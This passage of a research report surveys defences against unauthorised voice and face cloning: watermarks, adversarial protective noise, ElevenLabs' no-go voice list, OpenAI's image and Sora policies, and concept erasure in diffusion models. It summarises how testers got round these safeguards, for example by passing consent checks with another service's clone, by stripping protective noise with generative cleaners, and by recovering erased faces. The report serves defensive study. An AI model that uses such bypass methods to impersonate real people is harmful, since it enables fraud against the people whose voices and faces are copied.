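Zhao and colleagues tested their codec on unedited clips and on clips altered in 14 ways. It never rejected an unmarked clip, and it detected every marked clip after MP3 or AAC compression. Its average accuracy was 89%. Half the test clips were unmarked, so it must have missed about a fifth of the marked ones.

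Three kinds of edit caused most of the misses. Two damaged the clip so badly that even an unmarked version gave a poor clone. The third was simple and left the clip usable, and the similarity of clones made from marked clips rose to 0.81. None of the tests involved playing the recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again.

Compression by neural codecs is a more general problem. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared a new watermark, DeltaMark, with two older ones. The table shows how often each detector found its mark after compression.

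| Compression | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| AAC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DAC (neural), hardest setting tested | 97% | 55% | 0% |
| TiCodec (neural) | 7% | 0% | 0% |

*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that a neural codec rebuilds sound from a limited set of codes, so a watermark that the codes don't represent disappears. *NeuMark* (2026) also found that older watermarks survive ordinary processing but not neural codecs, and that speed changes are difficult for every method it tested. As more software compresses speech with neural codecs, recordings could lose their marks without anyone trying to remove them.

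### Who would look for it?

No voice-cloning developer appears to have promised to honour a watermark in someone else's recording. Alania-2, for example, relies on the user's statement of consent for its instant clones. Saygili and colleagues had no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring that consent.

Developers would also have to agree on which mark to look for. Zhao and colleagues' model recognises AudioSeal watermarks, but they acknowledge that it falls short on recordings with a watermark it was not trained to detect. Central banks avoided this problem by printing the same pattern of five circles on many currencies.

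The closest thing to a common standard is a written label in the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a technical standard for attaching information about a file's origin. Slides by Adobe (2023) list a "do not train" statement in that system, with separate permissions for AI training, generative AI training, AI inference and data mining. The inference permission is the most relevant to zero-shot cloning because it covers running a finished model.

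As of January 2026, the coalition's specification no longer includes a standard statement about training or data mining, though other groups can add one (C2PA, 2026). CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* now provides one, but hardly anyone uses it. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, a survey of 502 publishers' websites, found the label in images from only one publisher, IPTC itself, a standards body for the news industry. The label is also stored beside the sound rather than in it, so re-recording the audio removes it.

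SonicOrigin, a company that sells tools for managing creators' rights, embeds in digital content an identifier that points to a registry of permissions. According to Net Influencer's *SonicOrigin Is Embedding Creator Rights Into Digital Content to Govern AI Training*, owners can allow AI training, refuse it or set a price. But developers still have to check the registry, and a permission about training may not cover a model that needs only a reference clip to clone a voice.

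### Noise that disguises the speaker

Protective noise doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It consists of small changes to a recording, computed so that a cloning model misreads whose voice it is. If E(x) is the speaker embedding of a recording x, the software looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise similarity(E(x + δ), E(x)), with the audible change below a set limit

The software calculates how changing each part of the recording would move the embedding. It makes a small change in the most useful direction, checks the result against the limit and repeats, often hundreds of times. Some systems move the embedding towards a specific other speaker's instead of just away from the original.

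*AntiFake* (2023) was an influential early system of this second kind. According to WUSTL-CSPL's *AntiFake* code repository, it chose the other speaker using embedding comparisons and people's judgments of which voices sounded different. Publishers can't know which model an impersonator will use, so AntiFake computed its noise against several models at once. The paper reported a protection rate of over 95% in tests on five speech generators.

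*E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to newer generators and to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually needs a transcript of the recordings, which cloning services produce with speech recognition software. E2E-VGuard's noise causes errors in that transcript, so the model learns to mispronounce text, in addition to learning the wrong voice.

E2E-VGuard reduced the average similarity between speaker and clone from 0.60 to 0.16 on seven open zero-shot models, while AntiFake reduced it to 0.22. On commercial services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, E2E-VGuard reduced it from 0.69 to 0.20. The noise also still worked after re-recording. Zhang and colleagues played ten clips through a laptop and recorded them on phones about a metre away. Clones made from the protected recordings had an average similarity of 0.07 to the speaker, compared with 0.49 for clones made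 from unprotected ones.

The drawback is that this protection makes the recording sound worse. Speech protected by E2E-VGuard in its stronger voice-hiding mode scored 1.95 on a standard quality scale that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. *VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this kind of disruption because it is only meant to trace clones, but a system that prevents cloning has to disturb the features a model uses to recognise a voice.

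In *Silence-the-Mimic*, Xu (2026) tried to make the noise harder to hear. A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch, so Xu's software estimates how much noise each part of the spectrogram can conceal. After every step, it cuts back any change that exceeds that limit. The process takes only 80 steps and one to four seconds per clip, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake at its normal settings.

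Xu measured how often speaker recognition networks rejected the clones. An ECAPA-TDNN network rejected at least 95% of the clones from three of the four open models tested, but only 66% from the fourth. The noise was not designed against ElevenLabs' model, and the average rejection rate for clones from that model was 71.5%. AntiFake's rate there was higher, at 81.8%, but its quality score was lower, at 1.22 compared with 2.47 for Xu. Xu gave no rejection rate for clones that ElevenLabs made from unprotected clips, so the noise may not have caused every rejection.

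### Cleaning the noise away

An impersonator can try to clean the recording before cloning it. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of protective noise against six cloning methods. Before cleaning, fewer than 20% of the clones passed as the real speaker in automatic checks. After cleaning with the best existing method, about 60% passed. With the paper's own new method, 71% or 82% passed, depending on the network doing the checking. Twenty listeners also found these clones closer to the original speakers.

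Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. In *TTS-Guard* (2026), cleaning reduced AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) studied the related problem of using noise to protect anonymised speech, and found one cleaning method that almost completely removed the protection at moderate noise levels. That method needed a lot of computing power, and most of the others damaged the speech as well as the noise.

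Protective noise works better against ordinary noise reduction. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open cloning models on recordings with noise from *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system designed to resist fine-tuning. A standard denoiser recovered some of the lost quality, but most clones were still clearly worse than those made from clean recordings. Xu's noise also held up against four simple kinds of processing, with at least 91% of clones still rejected on the one model tested.

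These findings are compatible because the cleaning methods are very different. A standard denoiser removes sounds that resemble background noise, while the strongest cleaners use generative models to rebuild the speech. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Xu tested a cleaner that rebuilds speech. Protective noise may therefore stop a casual impersonator who uploads a clip unaltered or runs it through a common audio tool, but it is much less reliable against someone prepared to find and run specialised software.

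Designing the noise with a known cleaner in mind doesn't solve the problem. When Fan and colleagues gave the protector full access to their cleaner, over 80% of clones still passed one of the automatic checks. *SceneGuard* (2025) replaces inaudible noise with natural background sounds that suit the recording, on the theory that these are harder for software to separate from the speech. Such sounds might be acceptable in a video filmed on a street, but they would be out of place in an audiobook.

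Impersonators also gain an advantage over time, because the noise in a recording can't change once it is public, while cleaning methods and cloning models continue to improve. A clip that resists every cleaning method today might be easy to clone in a few years.

### Recordings already in circulation

Unlike a central bank, which can add a feature to new banknotes and withdraw the old ones, speakers can't withdraw recordings that other people have already copied. They don't control many new recordings either, such as phone calls, voicemails and bystanders' videos, which carry no mark unless the person recording adds one. *LambdaMark* (2026) also lists leaked recordings and fraudulent calls made to capture someone's voice. Such a call would get three seconds of speech from most people before they hung up.

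Tests of protective noise usually leave this problem out. Xu and SafeSpeech both assume that the impersonator can get only protected recordings of the victim, which is plainly false for a well-known politician.

Marking is more useful for people who have few public recordings of their voice, such as a voice actor starting a career. An established actor might use it for a new character whose voice differs from earlier roles. Marking could also make it harder to fine-tune a model on a voice, since fine-tuning takes minutes of good speech rather than seconds, and a publisher's new audiobooks may be the best source. For this kind of work, an inaudible watermark suits customers better than protective noise, but it won't prevent cloning until developers agree to check for it.

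### Marks that only trace a clone

Until then, a watermark in a recording may be more useful as evidence. Li and colleagues' VoiceMark watermark carries over from the reference clip into the clone. Their detector was over 95% accurate on zero-shot clones, compared with about 50% for earlier methods. LambdaMark is meant for models fine-tuned on an actor's recordings, and would let the actor show that a clone came from those recordings. *AUDIO WATERMARK* does something similar for owners of large voice collections, and Resemble AI, a voice-cloning company, offers businesses its own watermark for this purpose.

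Developers can also watermark the speech that their models generate. Resemble AI's open model Chatterbox does so by default, according to *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), but Alania-2 does not yet. A watermark can show that a clip is synthetic and, if it contains a message, which model or customer produced it. This helps investigators afterwards, but it does not stop the model from cloning a voice, and someone who answers a call in a relative's cloned voice is unlikely to have a detector running.

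## What have voice-cloning companies' own blocks achieved?

A company that runs its voice generator on its own computers can block a voice without retraining the model or waiting for other developers to agree on a watermark. ElevenLabs has done this since 2024 with a list of "no-go voices". Most of the evidence on how well the list works comes from journalists and campaign groups who tested the service, because the company publishes very little.

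### How ElevenLabs came to block voices

In January 2023, users of ElevenLabs' test version posted cloned celebrity voices on the message board 4chan. In one clip, a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. The company said it could trace any clip to its creator, and was considering asking for full identification or checking every request by hand. It also put cloning behind a paywall. ElevenLabs admitted that this "won't always prevent abuse", according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used*, but expected less anonymous users to be more careful.

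A year later, cloning required a credit card, but this did not prevent the fake Biden call. ElevenLabs' rules at the time allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell the clip was a parody, so the company had no general ban on cloning Biden's voice.

The call also showed how hard it can be to trace a clone. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that ElevenLabs' own detector gave the phone recording only a 2% chance of being synthetic or coming from its software. Pindrop, a voice security company, removed the background noise and silence, split the recording into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. It concluded that ElevenLabs' technology had almost certainly produced the call. ElevenLabs' detector then gave the cleaned recording an 84% match. ElevenLabs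 suspended the customer's account, but voters had already received the call.

ElevenLabs then introduced its no-go voices block, an input filter. An early version of its help page, *What are No-Go Voices?*, described the block as covering political figures, including those in US and UK elections. The page later referred more broadly to "prominent public figures". By October 2026, according to the company's *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), the block was meant to cover public officials, political candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures", and the company was adding voices as new elections approached.

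ElevenLabs does not publish the names on the list, the cutoff for a match or the error rates. The best indication of the list's size is that it covers hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, which summarises the company's response to a 2025 investigation. Secrecy may make the filter a little harder to study, as it did with banknote detection, but it also prevents a candidate in a small country from looking up whether the block applies to them.

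### What the tests found

In 2024, 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that users could still clone the voices of Biden and celebrities such as Taylor Swift.

A larger test followed in May 2024. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked six popular services to imitate eight American, British and European politicians. They requested five false statements in each politician's voice, such as telling people not to vote because of a bomb threat, for a total of 40 attempts per service.

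| Service | Convincing clone | Unconvincing clone | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 1 | 25 |
| Veed | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Descript | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |

ElevenLabs blocked all five statements in the voices of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, and none in those of Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen or Thierry Breton. The 25 refusals represent only five recognised voices, too few to estimate an error rate. Macron, von der Leyen and Breton may not have been on the list, or the filter may have worked badly outside English. ElevenLabs said on its help page that it was still extending the block to other languages.

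The test also provides little evidence about whether the block stops people who try to evade it. The researchers used a workaround only on Veed, Descript and Invideo AI, which required a recording of the speaker reading a set statement. They made that recording with a different cloning service and passed the consent check at all three companies, though some of the resulting clones were poor.

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a study of six voice-cloning companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the researchers had tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only required users to tick a box or make a similar statement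 that they had the right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that these four companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the researchers bypassed this too, according to NBC Miami. Only Descript's requirement for a spoken consent statement was somewhat effective, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate had already bypassed it with a clone from another service.

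ElevenLabs did best of six in one study and was among the worst in the other because the studies tested different people, and a list of famous voices doesn't protect an employee of Consumer Reports. ElevenLabs also has a live consent check called Voice CAPTCHA, but its *Safety* page mentions required verification only for the Professional Voice Cloning tool.

In July 2026, after a further test of Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), working with law students at UCLA, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate the company. According to its *Draft Complaint* (2026), testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. They also cloned the voice of a private individual. The service accepted scripts from well-known scams, including one in which a panicked grandchild asks for $5,000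 in bail.

Speechify had begun asking users to read a script aloud, but did not check whether they did. Users also had to tick a box confirming that the voice did not belong to a celebrity or politician. The complaint is one side's case against the company, but the finding about Biden agrees with the 2024 test, in which Speechify blocked nobody. There appears to be no similar public retest of the other five companies.

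### People who are not on the list

In February 2024, Consumer Reports asked Americans whether a scammer had ever called them in a familiar voice. Most of the replies that Brookman quotes describe calls from supposed grandchildren. One man who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence was fooled by a call in which his nephew seemed to be in trouble and the caller knew family details. Nobody confirmed that the callers used AI, but if they did, blocking a list of public figures' voices would not have stopped them.

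Some working actors are neither famous nor unknown. The voice actor Allegra Clark found a clone of her voice in a sexually explicit scene, according to OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry describes ElevenLabs' response as unsatisfactory. In September 2025 the company announced a voice identification system to protect actors, developed with the organisation AILAS.

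Blocking a list of celebrity voices could still prevent serious fraud. Brookman cites a person who reportedly lost $690,000 after watching a fake Elon Musk promote an investment.

### Companies that restrict the customer

In March 2024, before it offered voice cloning to the public, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that copies a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) argued that any wide release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a no-go list to prevent the creation of voices "too similar to prominent figures".

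In the meantime, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent and could not let individual users create their own voices. One partner, a hospital group, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video made for a school project.

OpenAI has since relaxed these limits. For a time, according to The Decoder, developers could use only its preset voices. As of 2026, eligible business customers can copy a voice, but OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide requires a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase, as well as the sample to copy. A patient who can no longer speak might not be able to provide the consent recording. It is unclear whether OpenAI also runs the no-go list it proposed.

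Other large companies have also limited access to voice cloning. Microsoft was holding back its voice cloning from wide release in 2025, according to Biometric Update. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepts reference clips of up to two minutes, but only customers on its Enterprise plan can create voices through its programming interface.

Google's recent measures act mostly after someone has made a clone. It supplies ElevenLabs with SynthID, a watermark that identifies generated speech. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube, Google's video site, added voice matching in September 2026 to the system that looks for AI copies of its creators. This could help a creator find a fake video, but it can't detect a cloned voice on a phone call.

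A company that restricts access checks the customer or the speaker's consent, so it avoids the errors a filter makes in recognizing voices. But restricting access also keeps out many people with harmless uses, and they may turn to a service with fewer checks.

### Likeness without a recording

A model can produce a voice that resembles a famous person's even without being given a recording of that person. In 2024, the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, sounded like her. Johansson had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*, which made the resemblance more noticeable. In a statement included in TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked*, she said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" when she heard the demonstration.

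In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), OpenAI says instead that it made the voices solely from recordings of professional actors, chosen in a process that began in May 2023.

If the voice was the hired actor's, an input filter with Johansson on its list would have been checking a clip of somebody else. A strict cutoff might have refused the actor, who was selling their own natural voice, while a looser one would have let through a voice that many listeners took for Johansson's. Better speaker recognition would not settle the dispute, which was about how much one person is allowed to sound like another, and the film encouraged people to hear a likeness.

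OpenAI now also sells prompt-to-voice, a feature that creates a voice from a written description. It requires no reference clip or consent recording and is available to all API customers. They can use the resulting voices with GPT-Live-1, a conversational model that OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Because there is no reference clip to check, OpenAI could enforce a no-go list only by comparing the finished voice with the protected ones or by refusing descriptions that point to a particular person.

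### No published results

None of these companies appears to have published how many attempts its block has stopped, how many customers it has wrongly refused, or how often people have traced abuse to its service since the block began. ElevenLabs acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate users and miss malicious ones, but gives no numbers.

Outside tests don't show how often ElevenLabs refuses ordinary customers, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried only well-known politicians' voices. Wrong refusals could be common even with a good filter, because checking an innocent clip against hundreds of protected voices creates hundreds of chances for a false match.

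In January 2024, before the block, ElevenLabs's chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. He did not explain how the company had measured this. ElevenLabs had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If the other 1% of uses produced a proportionate share, they would account for about a year of continuous speech.

It is also hard to trace a cloned voice to the service that made it. The Biden call, the best documented case, took place before the block existed. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* cites a later impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, but does not name the tool used. Unless investigators regularly identify the service behind each clone, nobody can tell whether a block reduced impersonation or moved it to a competitor.

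### When customers can go elsewhere

Blocked users have been able to switch to a competitor easily. In May 2024, a user whom ElevenLabs refused could have cloned Biden's voice with any of the other five services in the test. Two years later, Speechify still allowed this on a plan advertised at $19 a month, although the Consumer Federation of America says the company bills for a full year upfront.

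The value of a block therefore depends on how many refused users give up, as well as on how many the filter catches. If d is the share of attempts that the filter recognises, and s is the share of refused users who get a usable clone some other way, then

share of impersonations prevented = d × (1 − s)

As an invented example, suppose a company's filter recognises 90% of attempts to clone protected voices, and 80% of the users it refuses succeed elsewhere. The filter then prevents 18% of impersonations. A perfect filter would prevent only 20%, but the original would prevent 45% if the share who succeed elsewhere fell to 50%. Nobody has measured either share for a real service, but the example shows why famous people may gain more protection when the company's competitors adopt filters than when the company improves its own fairly good one.

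Casual impersonators are probably the most likely to give up when blocked, since they may not care enough about a joke to open another account. A block also matters more at a popular service. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs' detector was one of the first he tried on a suspicious recording because so many people used its software.

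A block can also send the most determined users to services that collect less information about them. In the Consumer Reports study, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name, an email address or both to open an account and create clones. ElevenLabs could find and suspend the customer behind the Biden call, but a company with only a false name and a disposable email address might have had nothing useful to give investigators.

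Lax services also weaken the checks at stricter ones. The researchers showed this by using one company's clone to pass another's consent check, and Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, made this point in OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024). If every hosted service blocked the same public figures, casual impersonators would have far fewer services to use, though people with the skill to run a downloaded model could still clone those voices.

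## Do the same restrictions work for faces?

Users can get an image generator to produce a famous person's face by typing the person's name or uploading a photograph. The name works because the model learned from captioned photographs which face goes with it. Uploading a photograph is much like giving a voice generator a reference clip, and it works even for people who weren't in the training data. A developer can try to break the link between a name and a face, but users could still upload a photograph.

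### Breaking the link between name and face

Most of the research on erasing people uses diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. The model starts with random noise, repeatedly predicts which part of the picture is noise, and removes some of it. The prompt affects each prediction, so including Bruce Lee's name steers the picture towards his face.

ESD, a method from 2023 that researchers still use for comparison, reverses this pull. For an unfinished picture x at step t, a frozen copy of the model predicts the noise twice, once with the name c as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the name. Training then moves the altered model's prediction for the name towards

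target = ε(x, t) − η [ε(x, t, c) − ε(x, t)]

where ε is the frozen copy's prediction and η sets the strength of the reversal. The model makes its own training pictures, so the developer doesn't need photographs of the person.

ESD steers the picture away from one face without specifying a replacement. When *TEA* (2026) used it to erase one, five or ten celebrities, only 66% to 74% of the pictures meant to show them contained a detectable face. Part of ESD's apparent success therefore came from pictures with no detectable face, much as some voice models "forgot" a speaker by producing noise.

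Many later methods give the name a new destination instead:

1. The developer chooses a replacement for the name, such as the word "celebrity".
2. The original model processes a prompt that contains the replacement, such as "a portrait of a celebrity".
3. The developer adjusts the weights so that the altered model responds in the same way to "a portrait of Anne Hathaway".
4. A penalty discourages changes in how the model responds to other names.

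*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) used "celebrity" as the replacement for ten actors and models, including Hathaway. This resembles teacher-guided speaker unlearning, except that a word, rather than a sound, triggers the refusal.

A model may learn to refuse a simple portrait and still draw the person in a busier scene. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) erased the likenesses of ten people and tested the result on 2,000 pictures, using prompts at eight levels of complexity. A separate AI model rated how much each picture resembled the erased person. The average rating was 29.45% with an earlier method called ACE and 13.53% with training on 20 varied sets of prompts for each person.

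Pictures of two people are also difficult. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts that paired a person the model should no longer draw, such as Elon Musk or Bill Clinton, with someone it should still draw. Most existing methods either changed the whole picture or failed to remove the person they were meant to erase.

### Damage to other faces

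Erasing one person from a model can change its pictures of other people, because faces share most of their structure. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) compared its method, CARE, with an earlier one, AdaVD. The first row of the table measures how well the pictures still fit the erased name, and the other rows measure how much the pictures of other people changed. Lower is better in every row.

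| | Lee erased, AdaVD | Lee erased, CARE | Monroe erased, AdaVD | Monroe erased, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the erased name | 20.67 | 18.42 | 19.87 | 17.73 |
| Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 | 9.33 | 4.53 |
| Anne Hathaway | 6.39 | 5.07 | 5.43 | 5.01 |
| Melania Trump | 5.08 | 4.37 | 4.46 | 4.36 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 6.68 | 3.29 | – | – |
| Bruce Lee | – | – | 7.88 | 5.92 |

CARE removed the erased person more thoroughly and did less damage to everyone else. With AdaVD, erasing Marilyn Monroe changed the pictures of Tom Cruise about twice as much as those of the two women, so the damage doesn't simply depend on how much people look alike.

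Erasing one person can also damage a model's pictures of others with similar names. *Set You Straight* (2025) erased 100 celebrities from one model and had trouble preserving John Lennon because John Wayne was among those erased. In a related problem, erasing nudity in *UnHype* (2026) also partly suppressed ordinary pictures of "nude"-coloured cosmetics.

Researchers often test face erasure on long lists of people. *UnHype* and *SPEED* (2025) used similar tests, with up to 100 celebrities to erase and 100 to keep. *GRACE* (2026) erased 10, 20 and 50 people at once and reported a better overall balance between removal and preservation than competing methods. Long lists are probably easier to handle with names than with voices, because people who look alike usually still have different names, while a speaker unlearning method has to tell a hundred voices apart by sound alone.

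Erasure also works on video models, though with fewer people so far. *EraseSAE* (2026) removed five celebrities from two text-to-video models. Afterwards, recognition accuracy for the people the models were supposed to keep averaged 58.6% on one model and 61.5% on the other, close to or better than the results of every competing method.

### Erased people can often be recovered

Erasure usually stops a model from drawing a person's face when prompted with their name, without destroying its ability to draw that face. Researchers have often recovered erased people by finding other inputs that produce their faces. Tests with ordinary prompts can't detect this weakness, so *TEA* also tested attacks by someone with full access to a model from which ten celebrities had been erased.

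Two older methods, AdvUnlearn and DES, resisted these attacks about as well as the method in *TEA*, but did more damage to the model's ability to generate the people it should have kept. All three change the part of the model that processes the prompt. The method in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also increased the computation an attack needed to recover an erased concept. That may discourage a casual user, but an attacker who can run the model privately can keep searching.

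### When the user supplies a photograph

The image generator Arc2Face works from a face embedding instead of a name, which makes it much closer to a zero-shot voice model. *PIU* (2026) retrains it so that a protected person's embedding leads to a different face. Changing a few of the layers that carry identity was enough to suppress the faces of the people tested, and the model still produced realistic, consistent faces for others.

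*IREU* (2026) deals with generators that make new portraits from an uploaded photo. Part of the generator turns the photo into a set of numbers. The researchers made pairs of pictures that differed only in whose face they showed, and looked for the numbers that changed most between them. They altered only those numbers for protected people, because retraining this part to move its whole output as far as possible from the original would also disturb information about pose, lighting and everything else.

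The replacement face also matters. An earlier method, GUIDE, replaced a protected person with an average face, while *SUGAR* (2025) gives each person a different new face. *LEGATO* (2026) starts from a single photograph and tests whether the model has also stopped reproducing the person from other photographs. This test is useful because an impersonator is unlikely to choose the same photograph as the developer.

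In all of these methods, the model has to recognise a protected person from the photograph rather than from a name. It could therefore confuse people who look alike, just as an unlearned voice model could confuse people who sound alike.

### Matching faces against a protected list

Software recognises faces far more accurately than voices. In a NIST test using photographs taken at borders, an algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08% of genuine matches at a cutoff that allowed one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It ranked only 112th among more than 350 algorithms.

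With a list of 1,000 faces, a filter as accurate as Iris ID's algorithm would block only about 0.1% of photographs of people not on it. If one request in a thousand involved a protected person, about half of the filter's refusals would be correct, compared with 9% in the voice example. A voice filter with a long list would need a similarly low rate of false matches, but voice networks make far more mistakes.

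NIST also tests searches of large databases, which is closer to what a filter does. In the 2024 results, NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The largest of these searches now covers 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition software, announced in August 2026 that it had top results in the latest round.

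A filter would make more mistakes than these figures suggest. Border and police photographs usually show one person facing the camera, while users upload group photos, side views and people in sunglasses. NIST (2021) also found that algorithms miss more matches as the time between two photographs increases, so a filter would need recent pictures of the people it protects.

Even a very low error rate affects many people on a popular service. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that users create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in ten contained a real person's face, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of those would refuse about 300,000 images a week.

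### From a general block to an opt-out

OpenAI used to try to block all pictures of public figures. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes lists of blocked words and says that ChatGPT removed public figures' names when it rewrote users' prompts. In March 2025 the company switched to an opt-out. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new image generator in GPT-4o would depict adult public figures unless they asked OpenAI not to. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of child public figures, as well as sexual images and other material that broke its rules.

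OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. The company did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so anyone its models could depict would be able to opt out. An opt-out also leaves more room for satire and news illustration. But it protects only people who know about it, and it isn't clear how it would help a private person whose photograph someone else uploads.

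OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people are on the list or how often the block fails. It has published error rates for its image rules as a whole, which is more than voice-cloning companies have done for their blocks. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the GPT-4o system refused 0.7% of acceptable requests and produced a forbidden image in 6.8% of the cases that tested for one. On prompts from testers trying to defeat the safeguards, it produced forbidden images 2.9% of the time but refused 14.4% of acceptable requests.

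In later tests, checking both the request and the finished image caught more forbidden images than either check alone. The tests for OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 found that the prompt check caught 77% of forbidden images in the standard mode and the image check caught 87%. Together they caught 96%. These figures cover forbidden images of every kind, so the rate for real people's likenesses could be quite different.

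OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) warns that the newer model's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. It reports a 1.64% failure rate for a mixed category that includes compromising pictures of real people. It doesn't mention the opt-out, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still offers it in the same form.

### Sora and the question of consent

OpenAI chose a stricter rule for video. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) states that the video generator, launched that September, would block depictions of real people unless they had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo. Users could record their own face and voice and decide who could use them. In OpenAI's tests, the system blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used someone's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable requests in that category.

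The block on public figures failed during the invitation-only launch, when users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without permission. Cranston complained to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and OpenAI apologised, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. In a joint statement that SAG-AFTRA (2025) published on 20 October, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards.

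OpenAI required permission to depict living people but let users depict dead people unless their families objected, because it saw a free speech interest in depicting historical figures. After users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate found disrespectful, the estate complained and OpenAI paused depictions of him, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). The company said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness. Other estates could also opt out, Graves (2025) reported in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*.

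OpenAI later relaxed the rule for private people. By March 2026, users could turn photographs of friends and family into videos if they declared that everyone shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Several voice-cloning services were easy to misuse because they relied on the same kind of unverified statement, although OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos. People who had recorded themselves for the feature by then renamed "characters" could still see every video that used their likeness, including other users' drafts, and withdraw permission.

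These rules no longer apply to a working product. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developer access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to Sora's heavy use of computing power rather than the disputes over likeness. OpenAI has since considered bringing Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. In November 2026 the company released Images 2.6, which can turn an uploaded photo into a short animation, according to Sina's *OpenAI发布Images 2.6* (2026).

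In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted an AI-generated video on Instagram that showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in face paint and a furry hooded suit. gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026) noted that the video had no clear label. The paint and hood might make face recognition less reliable, but viewers could still recognise Altman, partly from who he was with. A service would also have to decide whether to refuse an obvious joke.

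### Restricting the picture instead of the person

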